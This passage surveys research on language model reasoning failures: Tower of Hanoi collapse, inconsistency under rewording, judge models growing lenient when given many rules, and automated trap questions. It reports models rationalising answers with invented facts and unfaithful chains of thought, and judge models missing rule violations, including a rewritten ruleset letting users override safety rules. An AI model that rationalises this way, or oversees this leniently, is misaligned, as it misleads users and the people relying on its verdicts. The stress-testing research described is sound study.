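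Third, Lawsen reported that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He ran only a few trials, and programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so the models may have recalled one. Even so, the result suggests that the models fail despite knowing the algorithm. This is another case in which models can state a procedure but can't reliably carry it out.

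*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer is an unlikely cause. The study used one model and ten trials per setting, so the eight-disk threshold is imprecise.

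On River Crossing, Gemini did far better than the models in the Apple study. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, the type on which those models had failed with three pairs, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but it is much easier than its size suggests because the same round can be repeated: two pairs row over and one pair rows back, with every actor beside their own agent throughout. The hardest puzzles for Gemini had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. These have few solutions and no such simple pattern.

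### What survives

These replies do not overturn the finding that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution, even with the procedure in the prompt and more than enough room for the answer. But a small, constant error rate per move would make accuracy collapse in much the same way, so the shape of the collapse does not show that the models had stopped following the procedure. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. If its errors were independent, it made a mistake in about 0.7% of moves, and the same rate predicts success on only 3% of puzzles with nine disks, which is where R1's accuracy collapsed.

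Early mistakes fit this explanation too. At R1's implied error rate, half of attempts would contain an error within the first 104 moves, whether the full solution needed 255 moves or 1,023. An error at move 100 of a long puzzle is therefore evidence against an output limit, but not against compounding. However, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. The position of the first error would vary widely by chance alone, but if Claude regularly failed earlier on larger puzzles, that would mean its error rate depends on puzzle size.

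Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by making R1 always choose its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier. This shows that random word choice isn't the main cause. The result doesn't rule out lapses, since a network with fixed weights can make the same lapse at the same place every time it processes the same text.

Compounding errors cannot explain the River Crossing failures. At R1's implied error rate on the Tower of Hanoi, a model should complete 11 moves without a mistake about 93% of the time. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, making its first error as early as the fourth move. River Crossing requires the solver to look ahead, while a simple rule gives each next move in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that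 the web also contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing.

Compounding also doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop in length in Gemini when puzzles were too hard for it. They interpret this as the model in some way registering the difficulty and giving up. When they had two copies of Gemini take turns, the copies kept writing at length and mostly made legal moves, but they went in loops without reaching the goal. The two copies did worse than one and began to have trouble at four disks.

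### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

If the Tower of Hanoi failures are slips in execution, similar failures should also appear on tasks that require no planning. Sinha and colleagues designed such a task, in which the model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers name one or more of the words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

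Without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half its attempts. The models also became less accurate as the task went on, whereas the p^n formula uses the same accuracy for every step.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, so the length of the text was not their problem, but a record full of errors still made them less accurate. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so they are likely to follow many errors with more.

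Reasoning removed this effect in Qwen3 models. When they wrote a chain of thought, they stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. But the experiment changed answers from earlier turns, not steps within a chain of thought. Shojaee and colleagues found that when Claude failed to solve a puzzle, it often stuck to a wrong solution it had reached early in its chain of thought, so errors within a chain of thought may still lead to more errors.

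In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right.

| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. On that assumption, GPT-5's reliability was already roughly the 0.9999 used in the worked example. But addition is easier to do reliably than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the position after the previous move.

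A model can make a wrong move because it chose badly or because it chose well for a position it misremembered. *LEAD* (2026) separates these causes by giving the model the best strategy in the prompt and having it write down each move and the resulting position. If the move is wrong but the resulting position is correct, this suggests a bad choice. Poor tracking is the more likely cause when the model writes down a wrong position after a correct move.

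### A different formula for accumulated error

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that p^n is the wrong formula even for simple repetitive tasks. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list, and report that a formula that assumes independent errors fits the results poorly.

In their account, attention is always slightly off. The small deviations add up over the length of the task, and the output stays correct until their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c reduces to

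a = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

When r is one in a million, accuracy is 98% at length 500, 63% at 1,000 and 22% at 2,000. A p^n curve that also passes through 63% at length 1,000 gives 80% at 500 and 40% at 2,000. With accumulated error, accuracy therefore stays near perfect for longer and then falls more steeply than the p^n curve predicts, with no change in how the model does the task. Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

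The formula fits most of their data well but fails completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects. A version that assumes the small deviations are uncorrelated fits about equally well, so the data don't show how the deviations combine. Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which develops two of the three models. Still, in the proposal, as in the small networks Liu and colleagues studied, small errors in attention can go unnoticed until the text gets long.

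### Longer chains of inference rules

Depth causes trouble for inference rules as well as for puzzle moves. He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, generated 9,600 problems from seven rules of inference, nested up to eight levels deep. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of these problems. The reward depended on both the answer and whether the chain of thought made the correct answer more probable.

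Targeted training on the rules raised accuracy on the whole collection from 13% to 60%, but accuracy on the deepest problems reached only 31%, so the model was still unreliable at depth. The 31% is not the success rate for eight inferences in a row, because the deepest problems also branch more widely and include seven questions about intermediate conclusions. The model that He and colleagues used was also small, so the figure is weak evidence about the largest models.

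### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Apple approach with nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles, then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

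Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics, because they expect a model that truly follows an algorithm to get worse gradually. But their description of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test. They note that each added disk doubles the length of the solution and that success should vary roughly as p to the power of that length, where p is the chance of getting each move right. Success would therefore fall abruptly even for a model that follows the algorithm with only rare slips. Their finding that improvements on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence for their conclusion, since a general gain in reliability should help with all of them.

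The models in this study are no longer the newest. Sébastien Bubeck claims that the problem has disappeared in models from GPT-5.5 onwards, but Utsho and colleagues tested none of those.

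## Whether the answer survives a change of wording or surroundings

Rewording a short problem can also make a model get it wrong. "If it rains, the ground gets wet" and "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" are logically equivalent, so a model that applies its rules consistently should draw the same conclusions from either. It should also interpret a rule the same way whether the rule appears alone or in a long list. Recent models fail both kinds of test, though some of the changes also make the problem harder.

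### Five versions of one question

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 base questions and four reformulations of each, giving 350 families of five questions, or 1,750 in total. Models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The table shows a family adapted from one of theirs. Every version also includes the premise "It is raining."

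| Version | If-then premise | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it rains, the ground gets wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | As in the base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | As in the base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | As in the base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

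The families cover seven categories, including syllogisms, nested negation and fallacies such as affirming the consequent. Some categories use other reformulations, which rewrite either the connectives "and" and "or" or the quantifiers "all" and "some". The next table gives the main results as percentages. Each of the last three columns shows how often a model answered both the base question and that column's reformulation correctly. "High effort" means the researchers raised the model's reasoning setting from "none" to "high".

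| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
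| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right but only 60.3% of the families. If it had been equally reliable on every version, and its errors had been independent, it would have got 94.6% of the families right (0.989^5).

Most of this gap arises because the reworded questions were harder for the model. The scores for the separate reformulations imply that it answered about 91% of all 1,750 questions correctly. Five independent answers at 91% would all be right 62% of the time, which is close to the actual result. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the calculation from base accuracy predicts a family consistency of 93.2%. The actual figure was higher, at 96.9%, so rewording reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

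A model can also fail a family without contradicting itself, by getting all five versions wrong. This explains at most four of GPT-5.4-mini's 139 failed families, because it got the base question wrong in only four. In at least 135 families, it answered the base question correctly but got a reformulation wrong.

Gu and Chen conclude that logical operations cause the inconsistency, since GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on contrapositives than on the passive voice. But rewriting a premise as its contrapositive can change which inference the model needs. The base question in the first table requires modus ponens, while the contrapositive version requires modus tollens, which people also find harder.

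Some errors on the double-negation questions may be differences in interpretation. In ordinary English, "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" can mean "Is the ground dry?", and the right answer would then be "no". However, o4-mini gave the intended answer 98% of the time, so the intended reading is not hard to find. The benchmark as a whole is also limited because Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates, checked them without measuring agreement between reviewers, and relied mainly on a single prompt.

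### What more reasoning changes

Setting reasoning effort to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points. Telling the model to think step by step, without changing the effort setting, raised it by only 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% at both settings, but its results within the categories changed greatly. High effort raised its family consistency from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", which Gu and Chen call quantifier reasoning.

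The improvement on nested negation makes sense because negations cancel in pairs, and a model that writes out its steps can cancel one pair at a time instead of judging the whole sentence at once. One question, for example, puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals" and asks whether the result is true.

The drop on quantifiers came entirely from abstention. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, compared with 5 when it did not reason. Gu and Chen marked all of these answers wrong. The model's other 131 answers at high effort were correct.

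Some of the abstentions may be defensible. Suppose the premise is that all the dragons in a cave breathe fire, and the question is whether some dragon in the cave breathes fire. In traditional logic, "all A are B" implies that some A exist, so the answer is "yes", but in modern logic it is true even if there are no A, so the premise does not settle the question. The paper prints none of its quantifier questions, so we cannot tell how many depend on the assumption that some A exist.

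A different reading of "all" cannot justify every abstention. Double negation leaves the meaning of a question unchanged, so a model that stuck to one reading would abstain on both versions or on neither. GPT-5.4 abstained on 24 of the 50 base questions and 38 of the 50 double negations, so in at least 14 families it abstained on only the double negation. Whether a consistent reasoner must sometimes abstain is a theoretical question, but a reasoner that abstains on one question should also abstain on equivalent ones.

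### Loops among dates, places and relatives

Answers can also contradict one another when the questions are not equivalent. A model that puts A before B and B before C cannot consistently put C before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for loops of this kind. They took 20 artworks or historical figures and asked models which came first in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 380 questions. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one, then arranged the items in a line so that few arrows pointed backwards. For N items,

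inconsistency = backward arrows / (N(N − 1)/2)

With 20 items, the denominator is 190. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because every pair would have an arrow in each direction. Finding the best possible order is computationally hard, so the researchers used an approximation that can somewhat overstate the inconsistency.

They also made up a map of 20 places and a family tree of 11 people. The prompts for these tests contained all the necessary facts, so the scores are simply error rates. All figures below are percentages. The map figures are for whichever direction, east–west or north–south, had the worse result.

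| Model | Artworks | Older figures | Recent figures | Map from coordinates | Map from a chain | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 9.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than o4-mini on dates. However, a loop among dates does not necessarily mean that a model has misapplied a rule. Lin and colleagues read through inconsistent answers and found that models sometimes gave different dates for the same event. That would also explain why the models did better on recent figures, whose dates they probably recall more reliably.

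But better knowledge of dates does not guarantee consistent comparisons. When the researchers trained the small model Llama-3-8B on the facts, its accuracy on artwork dates rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency barely changed. Another small model, Qwen2-7B, learned fewer facts and became less consistent.

The map results are better evidence about reasoning. One version of the prompt listed the coordinates of all 20 places. Another gave each place's position relative to the previous one, so the model had to add up a chain of distances. The model o4-mini did well on both, while R1's error rate rose from zero on the first to 27% on the second. GPT-4o's error rate of 73% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two directions, which suggests that it often reversed the direction. Lin and colleagues saw the same mistake when models compared two items in the opposite order from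 the question and did not switch the answer back.

The family tree used ten facts, such as "A is the daughter of F". R1 concluded from them that E was the great-grandfather of one person and the grandmother of another, which cannot both be true. (Lin and colleagues also gave models contradictory directions to see whether they noticed, which is a separate ability.)

### Swapping the two sides of a comparison

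A single careless answer can create a loop. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked instead for contradictions that a model makes repeatedly. They built 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". They had 15 models reason through each question ten times.

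A pair counted as contradictory only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" on questions of that type in general.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered "yes" by the same reasoning, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

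GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of such contradictions, at 13.49% of pairs. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended reasoning and 0.04% (two pairs) with it.

However, giving Claude more room to reason raised the rate slightly. On some questions, Claude declined to answer for lack of information when it had a small reasoning budget, but with a large budget it wrote a longer chain of thought and made up reasons for "yes" or "no". GPT-5.4, by contrast, abstained more when it reasoned more.

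Arcuschin and colleagues interpret these contradictions as rationalisation, in which a model leans towards an answer from the start and then finds an argument for it. In many pairs, the model changed its facts to fit the answer, for example by giving one film two different release dates. They also found that a model's internal activity partly reveals its lean before the reasoning begins. They acknowledge that the order of the names might instead affect which facts the model recalls. In either case, a reader who sees only one of the answers may find nothing wrong with it.

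The result seems fairly robust. Letting models answer "N/A" slightly reduced the contradictions for most models but did not eliminate them. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the contradictory pairs still met the conditions. The rest may have been due to chance, so the very low rates of the best models are uncertain.

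### Rewording that leaves the difficulty alone

A test of rewording is hard to interpret if the new version is also a harder problem. The chain of distances describes the same map as the coordinates, but a model has to do much more arithmetic to use it. A double negation adds a step, and a contrapositive may call for a different inference. Failures on these versions show that a model doesn't apply its rules reliably in every form, but the cause could be the added difficulty rather than the wording.

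Swapping the two sides of a comparison is a cleaner test, because the model needs the same two facts and has to compare them in the same way. Changing to the passive voice also leaves the inference unchanged. Reasoning models' low contradiction rates after a swap, and o4-mini's score of 99.7% on the passive voice, suggest that changes of wording alone now cause such models little trouble on short questions. This fits the earlier finding that o3-mini solved almost every problem in a test where specially trained models did worse when the researchers moved the plain facts to the start of the list.

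Changes that preserve the logic can still matter a lot for models that answer without reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for example, became markedly less accurate when a definition came before the facts instead of after them.

### One rule among 57

A tester can also leave a rule and a case unchanged and add other rules around them. This test matters for judge models, which are language models used to decide whether another model's response breaks a rule. Developers use the judges' verdicts in training and evaluation.

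*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 scenarios, each a user's prompt and an AI system's response. It used 57 rules from a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The rules range from "Be warm" to "Do not encourage self-harm".

Each judge assessed a scenario against one rule at a time, in separate queries, and against the whole list at once. The researchers scored "yes, this is a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. They assumed that breaking any one rule breaks the ruleset. The verdict Y on the whole ruleset C should then equal the highest of the verdicts on the single rules, so a judge is inconsistent on scenario s if

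Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s), taken over every rule c in C

For example, if a judge finds that a response breaks the rule on self-harm but none of the other 56, the maximum is 1, so the judge should classify the response as violating the ruleset.

All six judges often failed this test. They were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of scenarios when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40–80% when given all 57. Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift when the judge saw the rules together, almost always towards finding fewer violations.

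In one scenario, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take over driving from their drunk husband, and the response urged them to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this response broke the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule, but when given all 57 rules it described the advice as encouraging safe behaviour and found no violation.

The judges' verdicts on individual rules changed, but they had no trouble combining those verdicts. In one version of the test, they had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, and the overall verdict almost always matched the list.

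Some growth with the number of rules would occur even if the longer list did not make the judges more lenient, because a single "yes" among the separate verdicts makes the maximum "yes". Suppose a judge is too strict on 2% of the rules it sees alone, and these errors are independent. It would give at least one unwarranted "yes" on about 4% of scenarios with two rules and 68% of those with 57, even if its verdicts on the whole list were all correct.

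To check for random variation, Liao and colleagues asked each question five times and found that using the middle verdict gave similar inconsistency rates. But repeating the questions would not remove errors that a judge makes every time. The study has no answer key, so "lenient" here means lenient compared with the judge's own verdicts on single rules.

### When it is right to read rules together

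Lawyers routinely interpret one provision in light of others. Liao and colleagues cite the legal principles that a reader should consider a text as a whole and prefer interpretations that make its provisions compatible. The 57 rules need some interpretation of this kind, because one calls for thorough answers and another for concise ones. A judge that applies each rule literally may find fault with almost any response. Many of the largest shifts towards leniency were on rules of style such as "Be creative" and "Be warm", where it seems reasonable to excuse a plain answer to a plain question.

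Liao and colleagues reply that legal rules have an openly stated order of precedence, while a judge model may weaken a rule without anyone having decided that it should. They tested this by restoring the five levels of authority from the original Model Spec, the highest of which is "root" rules that no developer or user can override. Of the six judges, three became more consistent when the levels were stated, two became less consistent, and one did not change significantly.

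Next, they excluded cases in which a judge had overlooked only violations of lower-level rules. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios. The need to balance rules against one another can't easily explain this, because a request for brevity or warmth should never excuse a breach of a root rule. In the driving example, GPT-OSS-120B interpreted the same rule more loosely rather than citing another rule that took priority.

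However, a judge's stricter verdict is not always better. One response suggested that a user who felt unreal should gently touch the back of their throat to trigger the gag reflex. When given only the rule on preventing imminent harm, Gemma-4-31B judged this a violation after much hesitation, but that verdict is debatable. The legal comparison therefore explains leniency about style well, but leniency about root rules much less well.

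### Prompting, training and rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. A plain prompt asked only for a verdict on the whole ruleset, a second encouraged the judge to consider each rule in turn, and a third required a written verdict on every rule. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent verdicts.

| Judge | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
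| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 61.5 |

Forcing a verdict on every rule helped three judges and made two worse. Even with the best prompt, every judge was inconsistent on more than a third of scenarios, so skipping rules can't be the main problem.

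The researchers then trained Gemma-4-31B with a variant of the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The reward was higher when the verdict on the whole ruleset matched the maximum of the original Gemma's verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Gemma changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole ruleset but only 3.7% of those on single rules. Its reasoning also became longer.

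This training made the two sets of verdicts agree more often, but it did not test which set was right. Liao and colleagues say training the single-rule verdicts to match those on the whole ruleset would be equally valid.

The same training also made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but the model got there by almost always answering "yes", meaning that the response is a violation. With 57 rules, at least one of the separate verdicts is usually "yes", so a judge that always answers "yes" will agree with the maximum of those verdicts most of the time. Such a judge is useless because it doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

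The third remedy changed the rules rather than the judge. In a procedure called RuleForge, one program looks for scenarios on which differently prompted copies of Gemma disagree, and another rewrites the rules to reduce the disagreement. An automatic check penalises changes that depart from the rules' original intent. The researchers ran the procedure ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest scores. With these rulesets, Gemma became consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of the scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on about 4% of those where it had been consistent.

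Both new rulesets state which rules take priority, and one puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules. The automatic check found no departure from the original intent. Liao and colleagues accept the result as a valid reading of the simplified list, which had no ranking, but they stress that designers should choose the ranking themselves. In OpenAI's original, however, several of those safety rules are root rules that no user can override. A judge could therefore follow the new ruleset consistently and approve a harmful response because the user had asked for it.

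## Problems built to trap a reasoning model

A trap problem is easy for a competent person once they see the catch. A long Tower of Hanoi puzzle is hard but not a trap, because people find it laborious too. Traps are the most direct test of premise 3 in the argument for worry, that someone who searches for departures from a rule can find them.

### Four kinds of trap

| Kind | Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
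|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant cue | I want to get my car washed. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk | Drive |
| False hint | A price rises by 20%, then falls by 20%. How has it changed overall? Hint: equal percentages cancel out. | No change | It is 4% lower |
| Altered puzzle | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1. How much is the ball? | 5 cents | 10 cents |
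| No answer | Lily's child ran a concert stall near Cedar Road. What colour were the stage curtains? | Any colour | The question doesn't say |

The distance to the car wash is irrelevant because the car has to be there. The hint about prices ignores the fact that the second percentage applies to a larger amount, so $100 becomes $120 and then $96. The third question resembles a famous puzzle in which the bat costs $1 *more than* the ball, which makes the ball 5 cents. In the last question, the right response is abstention. (A user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer can also mislead a model, but then the pressure comes from the conversation and not from the problem.)

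### How a program searches for traps

People can write traps by hand, but a program can find them faster. A generator, usually a language model, writes candidate questions. A validity check removes any that are unclear or have a wrong answer key. A solver then attempts the rest, and the program keeps the ones the solver gets wrong. The results guide the next round, for example by prompting the generator to make the trap harder to spot in a question the solver answered correctly.

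The validity check matters because a search for failures also collects faulty questions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates have a wrong answer key, and the solver gets 2% of the other 9,900 wrong. The program keeps those 198 real failures and, if the solver answers the faulty questions correctly, all 100 of those too. About a third of the collection is then faulty. If the solver gets only 0.1% of the valid questions wrong, the faulty share rises to about 90%. The check therefore has to become stricter as models improve. The unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in the Apple study show that faulty questions can end up in a test even without such a search.

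### Requests that invite a pointless calculation

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind to build SaliTrap, a collection of 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated. A user might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation.

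Three language models checked each candidate request. The first confirmed that the task was still impossible, the second confirmed that the solver couldn't avoid the catch by answering a harmless side question, and the third rated how natural the wording was. A strong reasoning model then attempted the request. If it spotted the catch in a naturally worded request, another model rewrote the request to disguise the catch. The program kept up to five versions of each original idea and favoured those that had caused the worst failures.

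The researchers tested 12 models. The table shows six of them, with figures in percent.

| Model | Explained the catch and refused | Noticed the catch but complied | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

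Wu and colleagues call the last column "hard fails", meaning answers that never question the request. But the column must also include answers that raise the problem only after starting on the numbers, because otherwise the published percentages would add up to more than 100.

The study's published rates imply that GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the cases where it noticed the trap. The study reports 86.2%, but that figure leaves out every case in which the model recognised the trap and refused. Including those cases also lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53% to 17%. GLM-5.1 still often failed to act on what it noticed, since it noticed the trap in about 78% of its answers but avoided it in only 27%. Premise 4 is that a model may not notice its lapses, but here many models noticed the problem and carried on anyway.

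In a follow-up, the researchers returned to the cases in which four of the models had noticed the catch but complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the framing of the task suppresses it. But the models had already mentioned the catch in these cases, so they were likely to know the fact. The follow-up provides little evidence about the answers that never mentioned the catch.

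The framing seems to matter. Models avoided fewer traps when a request contained more numbers, and a general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible helped both models that received it. Requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility helped least. The researchers suggest this is because a model can write a perfunctory verdict and then ignore it.

Wu and colleagues did not collect answers from people, so they did not confirm that a competent person finds these requests easy. Some may be debatable. For example, they treat refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station as impossible, but many petrol stations have chargers.

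### Hints with a false step

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes* (again a different Zhang), trained a single model both to write misleading hints and to solve mathematics problems despite them. The model first attempts a problem eight times without a hint. It then writes two hints and attempts the problem eight times with each. The reward for writing a hint is

reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

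If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the hint scores 0.5. If the model solves the problem only once in eight attempts without the hint, no hint can score more than 0.125. The training therefore concentrates on problems the model can normally solve. This also avoids most of the fairness problem, because the hint doesn't change the question or its correct answer.

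The hints usually start with something true and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. One competition problem takes a number such as 72, finds the smallest whole number greater than all its digits (here 8), and reads the digits in that base, which gives 7 × 8 + 2 = 58. The task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that stay the same. The hint suggests counting only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. But every number that contains a 9 stays the same because its base is 10, and every single-digit number also stays the same, so the correct count is 279. In one failed attempt, the model rejected the hint but still answered 271 because it left out the numbers from 1 to 8. A wrong answer after a misleading hint therefore doesn't always mean the model accepted the hint.

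The researchers then gave hints from a trained model with four billion parameters to two proprietary models. Across seven benchmarks, the average accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 78.4% to 73.2%. Its largest drop was on Olympiad-level problems, from 67.2% to 54.3%. GPT-5.1 fell from 39.6% to 35.7%.

Gemini is clearly stronger than the model that wrote the hints, so a weak model can find traps that work on a stronger one. GPT-5.1 is a poor example of this. Even without hints, it scored lower than the small model on every benchmark, perhaps because it ran with little or no reasoning. The experiment compared misleading hints with no hints, so some of the drop in scores could come from adding any extra text.

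### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

A survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from the way language models work and affect many tasks. Limitations are weaknesses in a particular field. Robustness failures occur when a model seems competent until someone slightly changes the question.

The survey also compares models with people on inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one. It reports that models are weak at this and often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed. Answering "5 cents" to the altered bat-and-ball question would be such a mistake.

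MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, gives a rough idea of the effect's size. The usual solution method still works on its "simple" version but not on its "hard" version. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 93.9% on the simple version and 73.9% on the hard one before they trained it further. Some of this gap probably reflects a habit of using the old method, but the hard problems may also need more difficult mathematics. An altered bat-and-ball puzzle is a cleaner test because the change makes the puzzle easier.

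### Questions with no answer

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), short for "Don't Reason", contains 150 prompts designed to provoke unnecessary reasoning. A third of them, including the question about the stage curtains, lack the information needed for an answer. Others contain contradictory quantities or cite nonexistent documents. Engineers and researchers at the authors' company answered a sample of 25 prompts without special instructions. They averaged 82% accuracy, and at least two people answered each prompt correctly.

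In the main results, each model had to finish within 1,000 tokens, but reasoning models often write more than that before they answer. Under this limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini recognised none of the 50 unanswerable questions, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, recognised 42%. Without the limit, and with an instruction to abstain where appropriate, R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on the benchmark as a whole.

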